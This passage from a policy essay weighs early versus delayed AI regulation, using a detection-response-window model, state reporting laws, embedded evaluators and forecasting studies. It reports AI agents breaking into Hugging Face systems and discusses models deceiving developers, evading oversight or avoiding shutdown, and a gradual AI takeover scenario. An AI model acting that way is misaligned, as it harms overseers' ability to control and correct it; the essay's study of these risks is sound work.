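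Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that the choice between premature rules and dangerous delay is a false one, because people can change a rule when they learn more. A piece in the Yale Journal on Regulation similarly argues that humble regulators should act but keep their rules provisional. This is a good answer in principle, but it is less convincing coming from Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, who also say that rules tend to persist even when the evidence changes.

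Winter and Bullock point out that waiting can produce bad rules too. If a government that has learned nothing suddenly realizes that AI is about to transform society, it may regulate clumsily and much too harshly. Some of the problems in this section therefore come from ignorance, and a late law written in a panic could cause all of those problems.

### Which measures carry which costs

The table gives a rough judgment of how far each cost applies to the main kinds of early action.

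| Cost | Research and warnings | Reporting duties and public capacity | Binding, detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and effort that would do more good later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lost credibility after a false alarm | Yes | A little | Yes |
| Misuse by the state | No | Some | Yes |
| Wrong target | A little | Some | Yes |
| Persistence after the reason has gone | A little | Some | Yes |
| Advantage to large firms | No | A little | Yes |
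| Chilled innovation | No | A little | Yes |

Almost any early action has the first two costs, which are the ones Hanson emphasizes. Much of the case against early AI laws rests on the last four, but these are mild for a reporting duty. If companies are required to report the wrong facts, they waste some time filling in forms, which the agency can change.

General liability does not fit any of these columns. It binds firms without describing their technology, so it is unlikely to go out of date as the recording act did. But that generality also leaves companies less sure of what they might owe. DuPont's lawyers could not tell in advance how much a court might make the company pay, and suppliers resumed selling to implant makers only after Congress specified exactly when they would be exempt.

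## Early measures that leave the rules open

Someone who rejects a licensing regime for AI might still accept reporting duties and better-staffed agencies, because these carry the costs of early action in a milder form. Winter and Bullock have built a strategy on this difference, which they call radical optionality. Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and get ready to regulate well later, in case they need to. The argument has four assumptions:

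1. AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution could really arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to gain the benefits and limit the harm.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

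The third assumption fits organizational risk least well. Winter and Bullock support it with a comparison to nuclear weapons, but a bank's lending software has no military use. Most countries already supervise banks, though, so the argument doesn't need the third assumption in that case.

Besides the reporting duties and whistleblower protection described earlier, they want Congress to make the federal AI testing center permanent by law and give it more money. They also want to protect developers' models from theft and create a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They want agencies, not legislators, to define which models a law covers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost over 100 million dollars to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than 6 million on the final training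 run of the base model on which it built a leading model. An agency could have changed the bill's cost threshold fairly quickly, but legislators would have had to pass a new bill.

Winter and Bullock claim that all this would place only a negligible burden on companies. They describe the abandoned federal reporting rule as one email from each of about five companies every few months. Running the tests and describing the security measures takes more work than writing the email, but large developers do most of that work anyway. The claim is harder to extend to organizations that buy AI. If a report on automated decisions cost each of America's 4,000 or so banks $50,000 a year, they would spend $200 million a year in total.

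They defend almost unlimited spending on preparation by arguing that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth its cost, because so much is at stake. This argument justifies nearly any measure that might help, so a government cannot use it to choose among them. They also ignore Hanson's point that money not spent this year is still available next year.

### What each measure does to the condition for waiting

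An early measure can make waiting safer by shortening the detection delay $D$ or the response time $R$, or by lengthening the window $W$.

| Measure | Main effect | Cost if the risk never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Shorter $D$ | Staff time at companies and agencies |
| Whistleblower protection | Shorter $D$ | Some frivolous lawsuits |
| Outside evaluators inside developers | Shorter $D$ | Evaluators' pay, some risk of leaks |
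| Expert staff and testing facilities | Shorter $R$ | Public money |
| Rules that wait for a trigger | Shorter $R$ | Little, unless the trigger goes off by mistake |
| Duty to keep people who could take over from AI | Longer $W$ | Their wages, every year |

On the earlier assumptions, outsiders who took six years to notice and respond to automated lending, as they did with the bank conduits, would have a one in ten chance of being too late. A reporting duty that cut $D$ from three and a half years to one would remove that chance. In the earlier option value example, this would raise the value of allowing the new form from 27.25 to 29.5. The duty would be worth having if it cost less than 2.25, which is nearly a quarter of what society gains from the new form in the first period.

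When an AI developer already publishes a lot, most of the delay is in $R$, so staff and legal powers would help more than another report.

Almost nothing on Winter and Bullock's list lengthens $W$. Protecting models from theft does so in a sense, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. But to keep automated lending reversible, a bank would have to keep paying people who can judge a loan. Suppose it needs 20 loan officers, and a regulator makes it keep 40 and have them work without the software for part of each year. At 100,000 dollars each, the extra 20 cost 2 million dollars a year for as long as the rule lasts. The cheap measures are enough only if $W$ is already fairly long.

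### What California and New York ask developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering internal deployment. It requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use about every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

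This shortens $D$ for only one state office, because the summaries are exempt from public records requests. They also cover only catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage. A developer does not have to disclose what share of its research AI leads, how often staff overrule it, or whether it helps plan the company's strategy. Anthropic published its August automation figures voluntarily. The law does not apply to a bank or a welfare office that buys AI.

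The definition of an incident is narrow too. Loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins might not have qualified.

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they establish that it has occurred. Had this limit applied in the Medicare case, it would have saved almost four weeks, but it would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI documented the break-in. Winter and Bullock consider state laws second best because most states lack the staff to handle detailed confidential reports.

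SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" catastrophic risks. General California law protects anyone who reports a violation of the law. These laws might not protect an engineer who notices that nobody checks the agents' changes to the next model. Suppose 100 employees know of an unchecked change, and legal protection raises each protected employee's chance of telling an outsider from 1 to 3 percent. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 63 percent with no protection, 70 percent if the law protects ten of them, and 95 percent if it protects them all. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers even if nobody has broken a law. The New York act has no whistleblower section of its own.

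### Triggers and expiry dates

Winter and Bullock also recommend if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. Companies have made such commitments voluntarily, usually triggered by a dangerous capability. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic adopted stricter security and safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

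For organizational risk, the trigger would have to be a fact about the organization. A regulator might require a bank to slip 100 bad recommendations into the queue if its officers reject fewer than 2 percent of the software's recommendations over a year. If the officers catch fewer than 80 of them, the bank would have to retrain the officers before automating anything further. The rule would place little burden on careful banks.

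The trigger has to go off early enough for the response to arrive in time. Suppose the share of a developer's research that AI leads doubles every four months, and outsiders want a remedy in place before it reaches 80 percent. If the remedy takes a year, the share will double three times in the meantime, so the trigger has to be

$$80 \times 2^{-12/4} = 10\ \text{percent}.$$

If outsiders also see the figures a year late, the threshold has to be 1.25 percent. One that low would flag many harmless organizations, which is another reason to have prompt reports.

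Expiry dates deal with the opposite danger, that a rule outlives its purpose. In the worked example, a restriction with a 0.5 chance of never being lifted is worth 10.5. Suppose an expiry date cuts that chance to 0.1, but also creates a 0.2 chance that a deadlocked legislature lets the restriction lapse although the new form is harmful. The restriction is then worth

$$0.9 \times 21 - 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 80 = 14.1.$$

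This is an improvement, but if the chance of a mistaken lapse were above 0.35, the government would do better without the expiry date.

In the United States, some laws with expiry dates have become permanent and others have lapsed. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The law that provided for independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials lapsed in 1992, returned in 1994 and lapsed for good in 1999. An expiry date therefore makes legislators review a rule, but they may still keep it. Expiry suits restrictions better than reporting duties, because a gap in the reports would hide the gradual changes they are meant to reveal.

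### Evaluators inside the developers

Reports tell outsiders what a company has chosen to measure, while an outsider working inside the company can look for things it has missed. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers evaluations, but one of the two models involved had indeed not been released.

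METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to go further by embedding independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had started work there. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or exchanges with lawyers, and they generally cannot see the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove passages in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts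 go too far, which matters because redactions removed most of the most informative evidence from its November assessment of Anthropic's research.

METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

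OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, examining among other things whether models try to subvert their controls during internal use. Transluce has a six-week pilot, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

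This is narrower than what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another limit, which is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

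The restricted access to staff and messages is a serious gap in assessing organizational risk. A model's training records may show whether it deceives people, but an evaluator has to talk to managers to learn whether they still make their own decisions. None of OpenAI's four assessors focuses on that question.

### How voluntary promises have held

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The safeguards it added in 2025 were expensive and somewhat inconvenient, but the company could have lost its position in the market by pausing. SB 53 would not have held Anthropic to the old promise, because the law lets a developer change its published framework as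 long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

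Two months later the signatories agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, published on 3 December, reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance. At the time of the agreement, it was too early to say whether they would comply.

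If they do, companies will have auditors three months after signing, compared with almost 18 months for the audits in Illinois. Voluntary agreements can have a very short $R$. But the controls cover how models behave, such as whether they get into systems they should not, and hardly address how much of the company AI runs.

The record so far is short and mixed. Anthropic largely kept its promise on evaluators but dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI kept part of its promise on evaluators and presented its program as supporting the Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. Companies seem more willing to let outsiders examine them than to keep promises that would make them stop. Voluntary measures are therefore more useful for shortening $D$ than for lengthening $W$, at least while openness also earns a company some trust.

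### Hanson's alternative

People who want to wait can support some early measures for reasons other than AI. In his second 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson advised strengthening general institutions of control, partly to prepare for "whatever other problems the future may hold". A country that makes its courts faster or its inspectors harder to bribe benefits even if AI never threatens outside control, and those benefits may equal or exceed the cost of the reforms.

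California's suit against OpenAI shows how a state can use general law to respond to an AI incident. The state's attorney general sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which is specific to AI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

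So the state could respond without new legislation, though a judgment may take years. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, general law may need to be supplemented by a specific reporting duty, which might have routinely provided the information the attorney general had trouble getting.

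Hanson's example of a better institution is futarchy, a form of government he invented, in which people vote on goals and bet on how to reach them. Suppose legislators define an index from 0 to 100 of how easily citizens can get a wrong official decision corrected. Traders then buy and sell two contracts that each pay one dollar per point of the index in five years. One applies only if the government adopts a proposed rule on automated decisions, and the other only if it doesn't. The contract that doesn't apply is cancelled, and its traders get their money back. If the first trades at 62 dollars and the second at 58, traders expect the rule to help, and the government adopts it.

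Such a market would reward people for noticing a change early, which could shorten $D$. It would also let skeptics and worriers bet on their beliefs. But the prices can be misleading. If governments tend to adopt such rules only when things are going badly, the first contract may be cheap even though the rule helps. Outside control is also hard to measure with an index, and an organization that knows the index can raise its score without improving its service. Traders also need information, and a market on how often banks overrule their software could not pay out unless banks published the figure, so this alternative works better when reporting is required.

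No national government has adopted futarchy, and court reform is slow everywhere. General institutions may be the least demanding way to prepare, but improving them takes time, so anyone relying on them has reason to begin now.

### Who decides when to use the powers

An advocate of waiting and an advocate of early action could therefore agree on a lot, including whistleblower protection, better courts and some kinds of reporting. They would still have to decide when to go further. Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. A commenter on his article liked that it separated building capacity from deciding to use it, but called the decision the harder problem.

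That problem can cancel the benefit of preparation. Suppose a response normally takes one year of argument and four years of building. Preparation might cut the building to one year. But if people who trust the preparation feel less urgency and argue for four years, $R$ is still five years.

A trigger in the law would avoid some of this delay, but people can dispute whether it has been met. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A company that judges its own trigger has a reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor. An agency might have a reason to conclude that the threshold has been crossed, since that would give it more to do.

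Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that agencies with new powers will look for ways to use them. They reply that elected bodies should oversee the agencies, and that information and staff are not easily abused. The history of the Bureau of Corporations partly supports them. Congress set it up in 1903 mainly to investigate, and in 1914 absorbed it into the new Federal Trade Commission, which could order firms to stop unfair methods of competition. The move from investigating firms to controlling them took only 11 years, but it happened only because legislators voted for it. Congress can also take capacity away, as it did in 1995 when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had created in 1972 to advise it.

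They are more worried about power concentrating in the executive, so they do not ask for wider emergency powers. They say the Department of War appears to be abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries in order to punish a domestic company, Anthropic, in a contract dispute. They suggest, as one safeguard, testing whether AI systems refuse illegal orders and barring officials from using systems that fail. This would help with the danger, described earlier, of a leader who no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

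Oversight by elected bodies is a weaker safeguard if the president controls the agency and his party controls Congress. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that lets the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader thinks this makes it very hard to build the expert staff the strategy needs.

Governments can reduce the danger of misuse by dividing the work. One agency could collect the reports, the legislature could set the trigger in advance, and a court could review whether its conditions had been met. But each of these bodies can delay the others, so this protection makes $R$ longer.

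## Why people reach opposite conclusions from the same considerations

Hanson agrees with Winter and Bullock that AI may change how organizations work, that people are bad at designing rules for technology they have not seen, and that some arrangements get harder to reverse with time. They disagree about timing largely because they would put different numbers into the same condition, $D + R < W$. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

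| | $D$ (years) | $R$ (years) | $W$ (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change hardens slowly | 1 | 6 | 20 | 13 years to spare |
| The change hardens quickly | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 years late |
| It hardens quickly, but outsiders have prepared | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Half a year to spare |

Two people could agree on how fast governments notice and respond but disagree about waiting, because one expects a window of 20 years and the other a window of three. With a three-year window, preparation allows a response that would have been late to arrive in time, though a further delay of seven months would make it late again. With a 20-year window, the same preparation only raises the spare time from 13 years to 17.5, which is worth very little.

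Nobody knows $W$, so suppose an optimist gives the three-year window a 5 percent chance and a pessimist gives it 60 percent. In the earlier option value example, a government should allow a new organizational form if the chance of responding too late is below about 38 percent. Holding back is worth 21 in either case. Allowing the form is worth 28.4 under the optimist's estimate and 16 under the pessimist's, so the optimist would allow it and the pessimist would hold back.

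But if outsiders had prepared, they could respond in time whichever window turned out to be right. Both people would then allow the new form, which would be worth 29.5. The preparation is worth about 1.1 to the optimist and 8.5 to the pessimist. If it costs less than 1.1, they can agree to pay for it even if they still have different estimates of $W$.

People who accept the same considerations may still disagree about when to start preparing. Hanson's rule is to prepare just before the need arises, so under it the starting date depends on when they expect the change.

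### Four positions

The table compares Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Winter and Bullock with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and expects rapid change. None of them has published estimates of $D$, $R$ and $W$, so the entries are an interpretation of their arguments.

| | When the change comes | $D$ | $R$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | In a century or more | Short | Manageable with existing controls | Long, if control is worth its cost |
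| Narayanan and Kapoor | Over decades, in most organizations | Short compared with the spread of AI | Institutions can adapt as AI spreads | Long |
| Winter and Bullock | Possibly within ten years | Long, unless companies have to report | Years, without preparation | Possibly short |
| Kokotajlo | Within a few years | Long, because AI systems may deceive people | Too long | Short |

In a 2017 post, Hanson asked, "why not mostly wait and deal with any such problems later?" An earlier date would probably not change his answer, since he thinks a decade is plenty of time to notice problems. His answer would change if he believed in foom, because $W$ would then be close to zero.

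In 2017 he also asked his Twitter followers why AI risk might be a priority, offering three reasons: one AI takes over the world, future values are bad by default, or property rights fail. The last is the closest to organizational risk, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how something like it could happen without foom.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and recovering from failures, over restricting who may build AI. Very fast progress in laboratories need not change that conclusion, because they think organizations are the bottleneck. They would have to reconsider if ordinary organizations began to reorganize around AI in a few years instead of decades.

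Wiblin gives one reason why this has not happened yet. According to METR's rule of thumb, if a model succeeds half the time on a set of tasks, it completes about a third of them every time, a third sometimes and a third never. A firm can have the model retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but still needs people for the ones the model never completes. If almost no ordinary office tasks fell into this last group, one of the main obstacles to rapid adoption would be gone.

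Winter and Bullock argue that society "cannot afford to wait until transformative capabilities have actually been developed", but they say most of their proposals would be redundant if AI progress levelled off and transformative systems were clearly not coming. If such systems were imminent and serious dangers were already appearing, they say, preparation might not be enough and governments might need binding rules. News about whether or when transformative AI will arrive could therefore shift their position in either direction, but it would hardly affect Hanson's.

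Kokotajlo's main reason for acting early applies even without a sudden jump. In a 2022 online discussion of Hanson's views, he predicted that AI systems would gain power "slowly at first and then quickly", and that they would firmly control the future before the most dramatic changes began. He illustrated this with Atlantis, an imaginary island that Europeans discover in 1500. The islanders hire Europeans to do more and more of their work, but forbid themselves to learn European languages or ideas. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge, even though the change was gradual and the Europeans arrived as servants and traders.

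The story is a good reply to the claim that gradual change is safe. But in it, the islanders cannot learn from the Europeans, who eventually act together against them. Someone who doubts that AI systems would act together could accept Kokotajlo's dates and still reject his conclusion. A reader of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay on Hanson points out that Hanson has this doubt. The reader compares AIs with clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united but do not think of themselves as a group. If AI systems kept serving rival owners, outsiders could still use one organization to restrain another.

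Even people who expect rapid change disagree about what to do. Winter and Bullock describe a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the American government should stop private companies from working on transformative AI and should spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. They contrast this with the approach of Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, who wants to avoid a closed, centralized project by developing technologies that help defenders more than attackers. For someone worried about organizational risk, Aschenbrenner's remedy could be worse than the problem, because it would put the most powerful AI inside one secretive organization that also commands an army.

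### What counts as control

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the participants' premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgments. Definitions matter for organizational risk too. Hanson writes that organizations remain largely under control in the most important ways; for example, "none have so far destroyed the world". By that standard, the East India Company was under control while it governed Bengal. But if control means that the people an organization harms can make it stop, the company was out of control for at least 19 years. Two people could agree on every fact about the company and still disagree about whether outside control worked.

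### Disagreements about facts

People can quickly change their minds about when capable AI will arrive. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. A government that tied its policy to expert opinion about timing would have had only those two months to react, hardly enough to pass a law. Still, Karpathy changed his mind about programming tools, which is weak evidence of when a ministry will reorganize.

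Disagreements about visibility depend partly on how well people recognize rapid growth. Winter and Bullock argue that institutions often fail to recognize it. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year. An industry growing at that rate becomes about nine times as large in ten years. If software made 1 percent of a bank's lending decisions and its share doubled every year, it would make 8 percent after three years and 64 percent after six. An inspector who saw the 8 percent might reasonably think there was plenty of time. The example exaggerates the danger if adoption levels off early, as it sometimes does, and nobody can tell from the early figures alone whether it will.

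Reversibility is the hardest of these facts to establish. Outsiders will eventually find out when AI arrived and how long they took to notice the change, but they can be sure that a change is reversible only by reversing it. Small tests could still tell them something. Suppose a bank had to process its loans without the software for one week each year. If the backlog at the end of that week grew from 200 loans to 2,000 over several years, its regulator would know that the change was becoming harder to reverse. Hanson could learn from such a test, as could Winter and Bullock, and it would be much less disruptive than a ban.

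### Disagreements about values

Suppose everyone agreed that by 2060 most large organizations would answer to AI managers instead of people, and that nobody could reverse this. They might still disagree about how bad it would be.

Hanson is not sure that tight control over later generations, including artificial ones, would be worth the effort. As Carlsmith reconstructs his argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and lawless, or to want a future that has almost no value. Hanson disputes both expectations. He thinks people will design AIs to fit into roles made for humans, and that laws and social pressure will restrain them. He also thinks human values would change enormously even without AI, mostly through competition and chance instead of careful reasoning. He therefore sees fearing AIs more than future humans as a kind of prejudice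 in favor of one's own group.

Carlsmith disagrees about the facts, objecting that an AI can fit into the economy without having values like ours, and that the law may not protect people once AIs have most of the physical power. But he also grants, for the sake of argument, that later humans would have values we would find horrifying even after careful thought, and replies that this would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to want more influence over it.

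Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that we should ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after thinking it over. Perhaps Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong. If so, stopping its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Still, Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling later generations.

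This dispute matters less for the next few years than for the next few centuries. Someone who would happily leave the world to AI successors may still object to an unaccountable police force next year, because the people it would jail are alive now.

People also differ in how heavily they weigh a small chance of permanent loss. The optimist in the earlier example, who saw a 5 percent chance of responding too late, would allow the new form if irreversible harm counted as 80, which puts the threshold at 38 percent. If the harm counted as 600, the threshold would fall to about 4.8 percent, and the optimist would hold back without changing any belief about $D$, $R$ or $W$.

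Some scholars treat certain losses as infinite, so that even a tiny chance of them outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock consider this sound in theory but of little help in practice, because the benefits of AI might be infinite too. AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and a society made richer by AI could spend more on preventing catastrophes. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the overall danger, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. Infinite losses are in any case a poor model of most organizational risk. A tax office that nobody can restrain is a serious harm, but people can compare it with other harms.

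### Who has to prove what

When there is little evidence, the conclusion may depend on which side has to provide it. In its strictest form, the precautionary principle prohibits anything that might endanger the public until its promoters show that it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because every revolutionary technology carries some risk. The European Union uses a milder version, which also weighs the disadvantages of regulating. Winter and Bullock start from the view that new technologies have usually, though not always, benefited society in the long run. They admit that this rule of thumb is almost as rough as the one they reject.

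It is also a rule about technologies, and it doesn't apply well to control over organizations. Railroads benefited society in the long run, but farmers along the lines spent decades trying to get their freight rates regulated.

*Big bang, low bar* criticizes the journal *Nature* for dismissing fears about AI as fearmongering when leading scientists, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had expressed them. It argues that the bar for taking this kind of risk seriously should be low. But it takes much less evidence to justify listening to a warning than acting on it.

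People could agree more easily if they let the burden of proof depend on the cost of the measure. Suppose a measure would reliably prevent a harm of 80. It is then worth adopting if

$$\text{chance of harm} > \frac{\text{cost of the measure}}{80}.$$

A reporting duty that costs 0.5 is justified if the harm is at least about 0.6 percent likely, while a ban that costs 10 is justified only if the harm is at least 12.5 percent likely. Two people who put the chance at 1 percent and 25 percent should therefore both support the reporting duty but disagree about the ban.

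### An experiment with skeptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether people who disagree about AI could agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That risk is very different from the risk of organizations escaping outside control, so the results apply here only by analogy.

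The 11 skeptics included nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side in which they summarized each other's views.

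They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants and staff thought of about 250. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. At the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI, so the skeptics' arguments don't fully explain the change.

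The question most likely to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all. A "no" would narrow it to about 19. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, made little difference.

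Evidence that arrives before 2030 could still be useful. The calculation covered one question at a time, and several answers together might change people's views more. The skeptics also said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous behavior than to theory. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was such a demonstration, but it would not have settled the crux, because the agents kept running on OpenAI's computers.

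The concerned participants and the skeptics both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. They disagreed about how long capable AI would take to gain power. Hanson and his critics have a similar disagreement about organizations, and better forecasts of capability would not resolve it.

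### Long arguments and slow change

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, the two sides also started from different assumptions. Skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics distrusted.

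A reader of the institute's summary suggested that worriers need long arguments because they predict a break with the past, while skeptics can simply point to the historical record. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the conclusion has a chance of only

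$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

But the case for waiting has several steps too. Outsiders have to notice the change, agree that it is a problem, pass a law, and enforce it, all while the change is still reversible. If each of these has an 80 percent chance, waiting also works only about a third of the time. The concerned participants made a similar point when they summarized their own position, saying that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' summary of that position left this out. Someone who counts the steps in only one of the two arguments will probably find the other more convincing than they should.

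One skeptic thought the disagreement should not affect policy. For this participant, a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die called for the same response as a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. That is reasonable for a harm that large. Most organizational risks involve less harm, so the difference between 1 and 25 percent still matters when deciding whether to take expensive measures.

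Opponents in adversarial collaborations also often do not change each other's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### Whether the forecasts have converged since

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with a different group of 169 experts and superforecasters, and by 2025 it could check 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave it 24.6 percent. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical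 Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent.

This counts against relying on skeptical forecasts of when AI will arrive, but it doesn't show that the worriers were right about the danger. Across all the questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw.

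A spring 2026 survey suggests that experts and superforecasters have moved closer on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it comes before 2100. Respondents also forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among those who had answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap.

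Neither of these follow-ups included the 22 participants from 2023, so they do not show whether the two sides still disagree about catastrophe. Agreement about arrival would not be enough to resolve that disagreement, since the two sides already largely agreed about capability in 2023.

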